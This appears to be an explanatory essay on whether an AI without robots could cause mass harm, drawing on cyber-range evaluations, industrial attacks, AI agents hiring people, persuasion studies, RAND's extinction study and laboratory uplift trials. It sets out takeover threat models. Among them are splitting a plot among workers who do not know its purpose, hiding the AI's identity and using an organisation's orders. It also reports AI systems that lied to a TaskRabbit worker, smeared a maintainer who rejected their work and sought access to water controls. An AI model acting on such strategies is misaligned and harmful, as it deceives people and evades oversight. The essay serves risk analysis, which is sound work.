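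Recovery time depends largely on whether an attack stops equipment or breaks it. Someone can close an open breaker within a minute of reaching it, but a wrecked compressor has to be replaced, and replacing a large grid transformer can take more than a year. Most of these attackers stopped equipment without breaking it, so a more destructive attacker may be able to do more damage than these cases suggest. Preparation times ranged from years for Stuxnet to eleven days at the Polish plant, but Stuxnet's target, Natanz, was far harder to attack, so the difference doesn't establish a steady trend.

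These attacks are still uncommon. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Attacks increased in the summer of 2026, when attackers hit dozens of American water and wastewater sites. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* mentions flooding, drops in water pressure and advice to boil drinking water. The British plant in its headline was so small that a government source called it "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity.

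### What AI systems have done so far

As far as anyone has shown, people directed all of those attacks. Whether an AI could carry out similar attacks without human direction depends partly on how well it can move through a network.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models can attack computer networks using "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview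 completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), so some of the improvement could be luck. But an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, however, an early failure might alert the defenders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network.

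*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack on The Last Ones ends with the theft of data from a protected database. This would be a data breach, in which someone copies or exposes information while the machines keep running. A breach can be very harmful, and stolen passwords or plans may later help an intruder reach a controller, but the breach itself isn't physical damage.

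AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, comes closer to physical damage because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

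The American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitates a factory, with working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's attack goals. They received the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. One model also found a supervisory gateway with live connections to fourteen devices, which would have let it send commands while showing the operators false readings.

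These results are impressive, but a person had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models therefore had human help in deciding whether to act, even if they had none in working out how. Booz Allen also sells security services, which gives it a reason to publicise the threat.

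Planning a whole attack seems harder than the headline results suggest. The security company Frenos tested ten models on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans about 90% of the time. They fully succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the model didn't have. A person might notice and fix these mistakes, but an AI working alone would have to catch them itself, as Booz Allen's models sometimes did.

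Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used AI to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, called Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. The attacker apparently had no experience with industrial systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a gateway to the water controls as an important target without being told to, then looked for a way in and failed. Dragos found only known attack techniques, used faster, and no sign that anyone had reached the controls.

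AI agents also entered real outside systems without authorisation in 2026. But as of December 2026, no publicly confirmed attack run by an AI had caused physical damage. The French attack is the one in which AI is most likely to have at least helped. Ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports that an Iranian group suspected of the attack now builds AI models into its hacking infrastructure, and that researchers have found possible links to servers running Claude. The researchers have not shown that the model carried out any of the attacks. Even if it helped, people chose the target and wanted the damage.

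### What limits the damage

Intruders often get into a plant's network and then don't know what to do there. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty incidents from the second quarter of 2026 and described many attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Sending a command to a controller is fairly easy, but knowing which command will wreck a compressor takes training in refrigeration. ZionSiphon, malware written to attack Israeli water plants, destroyed itself because of an error in the code that checked its target, and its author never finished the part that was supposed to raise the chlorine level.

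AI is likely to weaken this limit more than any other, because much of the missing knowledge is in manuals and textbooks. Researchers at Claroty, an Israeli company that protects industrial systems, used AI to reproduce half a year of their own research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, according to Ynet. Repeating research is easier than doing it the first time, because the researchers already know there is something to find, but saving this much time would still matter to an attacker who had never worked in a plant. An AI outside the plant would find it harder to learn details that nobody has written down, such as a valve that sticks or a pump that staff have bypassed.

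Knowledge of one plant may also be useless at another, which should limit the scale of an attack. Freezers are an exception, because many shops use the same kinds of controller, and an attacker who understands one can attack hundreds. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about AI, warning that essential institutions may fail together if they share models or infrastructure. Large power stations differ from one another much more than freezer controllers do, which probably protects them better than firewalls do.

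Keeping a plant off the internet protects it only partly. People carried Stuxnet into Natanz. At the smaller Polish plant, attackers reached a controller on a private mobile network, separate from the internet, through a wind farm on the same network. CERT Polska found that many Polish organisations had set up such networks in the same insecure way. An AI might also persuade a member of staff to connect something. Isolation still slows intruders down and gives defenders more chances to notice them, and in Booz Allen's tests it sometimes forced the models to look for another route.

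Mechanical safety devices are more dependable because they respond directly to the physical process. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, whatever the controller commands. If the water tank in the earlier example had an overflow pipe at 3.8 metres, the false reading would waste water but wouldn't flood the building, provided the pipe could carry as much as the pump delivered. But such devices guard only against the dangers their designers anticipated, and a relief valve can't stop the food in a freezer from thawing.

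Many newer safety devices are computers, so they too are vulnerable to software attacks. At two of the Polish sites, attackers disabled the protective relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model recognised a relay as critical to safety and worked out how it might take control of it. A physical switch can make such devices much harder to attack. The safety controllers in the Triton case had a key switch that blocks remote reprogramming, but staff had left the switch in the position that allows it. One of the models Booz Allen tested couldn't start a motor because someone had set the motor to local control.

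When the controls fail, people can often run a plant by hand, as they did in Ukraine, but only if the equipment still has manual controls and enough people know how to use them. Ukraine's older grid met those conditions, but a highly automated plant may not meet either of them. Manual operation also works better for a few sites than for many. People at the company that refrigerates blood plasma for France's national blood service noticed the rising temperature in time to correct it, but few of the 700 sites in the earlier attack would have had anyone watching the freezers in the middle of the night.

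An attacker that wants lasting control also has to keep its access while operators repair the system. At the smaller Polish plant, operators began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. An AI could keep working against repairs at many sites at once without getting tired. But people at each site can pull out the network cable, and the Polish wind farms kept generating electricity without remote control.

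## Can people act as an AI's hands?

The people who can pull out a network cable or restart a turbine by hand could also do physical work for an AI. The AI could pay, persuade or deceive them, or give them orders through an organisation it helps to run. It could also combine these methods, for instance by paying a courier and lying about what is in the parcel.

### The cat and the carrier

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, couldn't have made an unwilling cat get into a carrier, however hard he thought about what cats want. He says an AI on a server would be in a similar position because it would have to talk people into things, and that even an AI much cleverer than people might understand them no better than people understand cats.

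The obvious reply is that Hawking could ask someone else to pick up the cat. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute that Soares heads, makes a similar argument, in which the AI hires someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. It adds that people are easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats, because they cooperate and act on abstract ideas. Cegłowski's worry about understanding also looks weaker than it did in 2016, since language models learn from human writing and now converse well enough to change people's minds.

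Few people would object to helping put a cat in a carrier, but an AI that planned to harm people would need help from humans too, so its helpers would have to be unaware of the plan, indifferent to it or in favour of it. Cegłowski's argument still has some force against plans that require many people to cooperate knowingly.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares a hostile AI to a crime boss, and the comparison shows that people will sometimes do terrible things for someone they cannot see. In May 2006, leaders of the Primeiro Comando da Capital, a Brazilian gang, organised attacks from prison that killed dozens of police officers and guards in and around São Paulo. However, those leaders had spent years building a membership held together by money, loyalty and fear of reprisals. An AI would start with none of these, although it could hold far more conversations at once than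 a prisoner with a smuggled phone.

### Paying

With $10 million a year, an AI could pay 200 people $50,000 each, not counting taxes, tools and rent. The same money would buy about 330 Ukrainian ground robots at $30,000 each. Unlike the robots, the people could climb ladders, sign for deliveries and repair pumps, and they wouldn't be military targets. The AI would first have to earn the money online, steal it or use money its owner had entrusted to it. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can already hire people on freelance sites such as Upwork once a user gives it card details or a login.

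The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, was made for AI agents to hire people. An agent posts a task and chooses a worker, and the site releases the payment after the worker sends proof, such as a photograph. In December 2026 the site invited customers to "Give your AI a body" and advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker. At that price, $10 million would buy 400,000 tasks. Ninety-nine of the tasks came through channels intended for software, and one account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart. That looks automated, but it doesn't show that an AI chose the tasks, because a person can use the same channels.

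Some tasks were harmless, such as delivering a cold Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona. An agent calling itself Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." Other tasks looked like preparation for fraud or spying. One was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact. Another was to create Google accounts for somebody else, with $12 to $15 offered to each of up to 100 people, and 87 applied.

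The site attracted many workers but gave them little work. Only 37 of the 303 tasks had the status "completed", and 35 of those listed no hired worker. Futurism's *Boss Moves* describes a site overrun with gig workers desperate for a job. The Wired writer Reece Rogers offered his services for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026). He took a taxi to collect flyers that weren't there, and a request to take flowers to Anthropic's office turned out to be a person's marketing stunt.

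A task that did get done ended in a similar dispute. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes how an agent called Klawfman offered $270 for the release of a lobster. A man put one back in the sea in March 2026 and filmed it walking away, then complained that he hadn't been paid for two days' work. The people behind the agent said they had sent the money. They had been involved throughout, so the AI wasn't really acting alone.

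The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick. That may be right, but an AI that can write emails and pay bills doesn't need the site to hire people. Couriers, electricians and temporary staff take bookings by email every day from customers they never meet.

### Persuading

An AI without money could try to talk people into helping. The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7,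 professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had picked the topics and researched them for about eight hours.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. An AI that had to speak at human speed, such as on the telephone, might lose much of its advantage, though the experiments tested only text.

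The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Giving pennies to a well-known charity is very different from helping with a crime. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study. The median political chat lasted 14 minutes, and a stranger online may not hold anyone's attention that long. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's 13-point effect had shrunk to 2 points. An AI seeking lasting control would have to keep persuading the same people, so this decline would matter a great deal. It matters less for a plan that needs one action from each helper,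 because the action isn't undone when the helper's enthusiasm fades.

A few people are also unusually easy to influence, which an average doesn't show. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika in 2021 that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this wise and told him he could do it. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and a judge later found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went. An AI that talks to millions of people could find others like him, but they are unlikely to be discreet or dependable.

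Users can become attached to an AI that isn't trying to recruit them. When OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o in 2025, many users demanded it back, according to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, which treats this as a sign of what an AI could do if it deliberately built a following. But complaining online takes almost no effort or risk, so the episode is weak evidence of how many of those users would have taken a risk for the model.

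### Deceiving

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center gave the model the goal of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a TaskRabbit worker, who asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the web browser for the model, so the test showed that GPT-4 could invent a convincing excuse but not that it could hire someone unaided. AI agents in 2026 can operate a browser themselves.

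People may also turn up somewhere just because a web page lists an event there. In October 2024, hundreds of people gathered in Dublin for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, after a website published a listing written with AI. Nobody had intended to trick them. In June 2025, AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village organised a story reading in a San Francisco park. The target was an audience of 100, and about two dozen people came. Both crowds thought they were going to something enjoyable and free, so neither event shows that an AI could get a crowd to do anything difficult.

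An AI's most useful lie would usually be about the purpose of a job. Krook compares this to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan. One worker could photograph a gate, another could rent a van and a third could deliver a box, and each task would be legal and ordinary. Mehta and Deshkumar found a system that already divides work roughly this way. It posted tasks asking people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to a web address where software could read them. The callers had no way of knowing what the answers were for.

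### Giving orders

An AI that helps to run an organisation doesn't have to recruit anyone, because the organisation already pays staff to follow instructions. A technician who receives a work order to replace a part seldom asks who wrote it. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. People planned the fraud, but the employee was obeying faces and voices generated by AI.

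Experiments in which an AI openly acts as the manager have gone less smoothly. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs staff refilled the shelves when it asked. But it sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and once promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blazer. Later that year, Wall Street Journal reporters talked another version into giving its stock away.

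The workers in these shops were reliable, but the AI manager's judgement was poor. Newer models are much more capable, so the losses of 2025 are weak evidence about how an AI would manage people now. RentAHuman describes a more recent trial, in which an AI manages a laundromat using hired workers, but its description, published by the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives no results.

Orders are probably the most dangerous of these methods because they come with a ready-made explanation, but they are limited by what the organisation normally does. A water company's staff will replace a pump without question, but an order to disable the alarms would puzzle them, and they could ask a colleague about it. Requiring a second person to approve unusual orders would help, as long as that person checks with someone other than the AI.

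### How many people can keep a secret?

Anyone who knows about a plan might expose it, whether from conscience, carelessness or hope of a reward. Suppose that each of 100 helpers has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. Each one keeps the secret with probability 0.98, so the chance that nobody exposes the plan is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. For all 200 people on the $10 million payroll, it is under 2%. If the 2% is a risk per year, the chance that 100 helpers keep the secret for three years is about 0.2%. So a large conspiracy of people who know what they are doing will probably fail, and one that has to last will almost certainly fail.

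The 2% is only an assumption, and it is probably much too high for helpers who don't know what their work is for. Suppose it applies only to five of the 100, who understand the plan, while each of the other 95 has a 0.1% chance of noticing something odd and reporting it to someone who works out the rest. The chance of secrecy is then 0.98⁵ × 0.999⁹⁵, or about 82%. If none of the 100 understands the plan, it is about 90%. A human conspiracy can rarely keep all its members ignorant, because somebody has to do the planning and coordination. An AI could do both itself, so it could avoid involving the people who would know most and be most able to expose the plan.

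An AI would gain less from hiding its identity than from hiding a job's purpose. Someone who knows that a job is part of a bombing can report it without knowing who is paying. But a false identity would still protect the AI after a helper talked to police, who would have to trace the employer. Workers on RentAHuman had little chance of identifying an AI employer in February 2026, when the site labelled the employer as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software channels.

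Real helpers aren't independent of one another, since one news report might alert all of them at once. In the extreme case where either everybody notices or nobody does, a 2% chance of each helper noticing means a 98% chance of secrecy, however many helpers there are. Conversation between helpers makes secrecy less likely, because a strange parcel and a strange phone call may seem suspicious only when considered together. The AI could keep its helpers apart, but they would still leave payment records and messages that an investigator could connect.

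People are also less useful when they know little about their task. A worker who hasn't been told that a box has to stay cold won't know to find another refrigerator when the first one breaks. The AI has to foresee such problems or explain more, and each explanation makes it easier for the worker to guess the purpose of the task.

### Refusal and the law

Hired people are most reliable at short, ordinary jobs that they can prove they have done, such as taking photographs, collecting parcels, renting rooms or installing equipment. An AI could also hire skilled tradespeople, as long as the work looked normal for their trade. It would have more difficulty with long projects that depend on hands-on skill, because it would have to judge progress from photographs and the workers' own reports, and the workers could lie.

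People can also refuse. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used graphing library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under a policy that required a person to take responsibility for such changes. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh didn't give in, and he wrote publicly about the incident. It is unclear how much the agent's owner had guided it. The pressure was clumsy, and a more capable AI might threaten to reveal a real secret or target a more timid person.

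An AI can ask someone else after a refusal, but anyone who refuses might report the request. If five out of 100 people agreed to an openly criminal request, and each of the other 95 had a 2% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one would is about 85%. Freelance sites can also screen requests before anyone sees them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, only one of them wrongly. They warn that a careful poster could get past the rules by rewording the task, and an AI would be good at rewording.

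The law works mostly by deterrence, so it does little to stop helpers who think their work is innocent. Krook explains that, under the principle of innocent agency, a hired worker's guilt is likely to depend on what the worker knew. An AI is not a legal person and cannot go to prison, and its developer or user may not have foreseen what it would do. Krook proposes holding users and workers liable for commonly known risks even when they intended no harm, which would give workers a reason to ask more questions.

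Controls on materials and payments don't depend on what the worker knows. A seller of explosives asks for a licence whether or not the buyer understands the plan, and banks look for suspicious payments. These controls cover only a small part of what people buy and do, but that includes much of what an attacker would most want. Police can also arrest the helpers once they discover a crime. That would stop a human gang if the leader were among those arrested, but an AI could hire new people the next day unless investigators traced the orders back to it and somebody shut it down.

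## Could an AI cause mass death without robots?

Hacked machines and hired helpers could do serious damage in many places at once, but they wouldn't kill billions of people unless they set off a much larger catastrophe. Researchers mostly discuss nuclear war, a pandemic and extreme global warming. All three could start without robots, because people already have the weapons, laboratories and chemical plants.

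### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for an AI to reach them all. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

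The team didn't put a probability on extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Vermeer doubts that such forecasts help policymakers, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls them wild guesses, though he has given a figure of 10% to 20% himself.

*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) summarises RAND's study of three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might give the AI a role in launch decisions, the AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the systems without permission. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them, too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

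A nuclear war could be the worst disaster in history even if it fell well short of extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some researchers think burning cities would produce much less soot than such estimates assume, but a war that killed even a fraction of that number would still cause mass death without robots.

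Deceiving the people in charge of nuclear weapons is hard. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. An AI might produce more convincing false evidence than a faulty satellite system, but it would first have to get into networks that governments guard closely, and then convince officers like Petrov that the evidence was real.

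Vermeer points out that a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994%. But 800,000 survivors would mean only one in a town of 10,000, and they would have to find each other. Communities that the disease never reached would have a much better chance of recovering.

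RAND judged that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. The main obstacle is that people would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and an AI would have to find and kill them some other way. RAND could not say whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. It thought an AI would need human assistance or generally capable robots for the physical work. Most of the AI's human helpers would probably be dead or in hiding by the time it was looking for isolated survivors, so a lack of robots would hinder it far more at that stage than at the start.

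The climate scenario came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual production of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat but said it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

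Production on that scale would be very hard to hide. Making 300 million tonnes in ten years would require factories, raw materials and a large workforce to produce 30 million tonnes a year. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that air samples had revealed unexpected emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas. If just 0.1% of 30 million tonnes leaked, that would be 30,000 tonnes, more than twice as much. Scientists took another year to trace much of the banned gas to eastern China, and governments would still have to close the factories after a leak was found, but a ten-year project would give them time to act.

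### The four requirements

RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launch systems or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
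4. It would have to keep running without people to maintain it, because it would still have survivors to deal with after society collapsed.

The first requirement doesn't fit the warning Soares gave at the museum debate, in which people die as a side effect of something else the AI wants. An AI that covered the world's farmland with factories and power stations could starve everyone without having extinction as an objective. But that would take a vast amount of machinery, so an AI without robots couldn't kill everyone this way.

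An AI could help start a nuclear war even if it didn't want human extinction and wouldn't survive the war. So although the fourth requirement is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could kill everyone, it gives us little reason to think that AI couldn't kill a great many people.

Vermeer doesn't think the risk justifies shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The last three would make extinction less likely whether or not an AI was involved.

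### What if the AI is already in control?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had overlooked how conquerors usually take power by force. They rarely kill all their subjects, but show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By its count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.013% of the country's population of 9 million. The Observatory argued that an AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

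This reply is right that more time would help the AI. Isolated communities are a major obstacle in RAND's pandemic scenario, but they would be much less of a problem for an AI that had decades to find them. The AI could also make people build the machines that would replace them, and so meet the fourth requirement before it harmed anyone. RAND's numbers are for a sudden attack on people who are still free to respond, so they don't apply to a population that has already lost control.

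But the reply takes for granted the physical force needed to win a surrender and keep control afterwards. The Dutch army surrendered to an army that had already invaded and was threatening to bomb more cities. The Germans then held the Netherlands with soldiers, police and the cooperation of local officials, while the Dutch government carried on the war from London. So a small number of deaths can force a surrender, but the Germans needed people on the ground to keep control, and even then the occupation ended after five years.

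An AI without robots would need people to do the job of an occupying army. Historical genocides show that some people will kill others on orders, especially if they expect to be spared. The last of these killers would have no reason to obey if they understood that they would be killed too, so the AI would have to keep deceiving them or have machines ready to take over. This argument is about future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

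The Observatory also objected that an advanced AI wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND examined, and that people can't expect to predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. This objection is a fair reason not to treat RAND's list as complete, but it isn't evidence that a fourth method exists, and no study could refute the objection.

### Can AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

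Nuclear weapons already exist, but creating a new disease would take skilled laboratory work. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps with that work. AI models do very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a written test can't show whether someone who has never worked in a laboratory could use the answers.

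Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together modelled making a virus, using a stand-in that doesn't cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

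Four of the AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the others (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

which on its face means that AI made people slightly less successful. With only nine successes, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the tasks turned out to be much harder than that. They calculate that if AI had really doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

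Other measurements from the trial suggest that AI may have helped. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI users completed the step. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

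None of the participants had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Even the nine who finished therefore showed only some of the skills needed to make a virus, and turning a virus into a weapon would take further work.

People first took the trial as a sign that beginners lacked hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that the models had often given wrong advice. They had read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, 56 AI users appeared to have chosen suitable materials, yet only 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. The 2026 models that the team tested no longer made several of the same mistakes.

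The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, this is a strong reason not to apply the 2025 result to current systems. The participants had models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. All are now well out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

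Newer evidence comes mostly from tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models alone often did better than the beginners using them. This matters because a hostile AI would give the instructions itself and wouldn't depend on a beginner to ask the right questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

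The most recent trial provides little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes how participants had five hours to write a plan with one of two AI models and did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model substantially helped beginners, but the sample was small and one participant's result was an outlier. The company says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models yet.

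Better laboratory skills would increase the danger less than proportionally, because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found that AI improved laboratory skills fivefold, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. A hostile AI could also try to hire trained staff, but they would be more likely than beginners to recognise what they were working on.

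### Yudkowsky's molecular machines

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent AI could avoid most of this laboratory work. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he imagined one that designs microscopic machines entirely by calculation. It buys the starting molecules from companies that make them to order, and a person who doesn't know their purpose mixes them. They form a tiny factory that builds better machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

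Machines that copied themselves and drifted everywhere would remove most of the obstacles in RAND's study, if they were possible. The AI wouldn't need a workforce to make them, and they would reach remote communities before anyone thought of isolating. The AI would need people to do physical work only once, for a few minutes. Vermeer mentions that some people expect AI to use nanotechnology, meaning engineering at the scale of molecules, but his team didn't analyse it.

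Yudkowsky called the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better that people haven't thought of. Showing that this design wouldn't work would therefore not change his mind. But if the scenario is impossible, his argument loses its only concrete example.

The dispute over whether such machines are possible is much older than the essay. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that a machine couldn't place atoms one by one. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space where the reaction happens, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines wouldn't use fingers but would bring reactive molecules together in the right position,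 much as the molecular machinery in cells does when it builds proteins. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and can make only the kinds of material found in living things.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing could become, and it recommended experiments.

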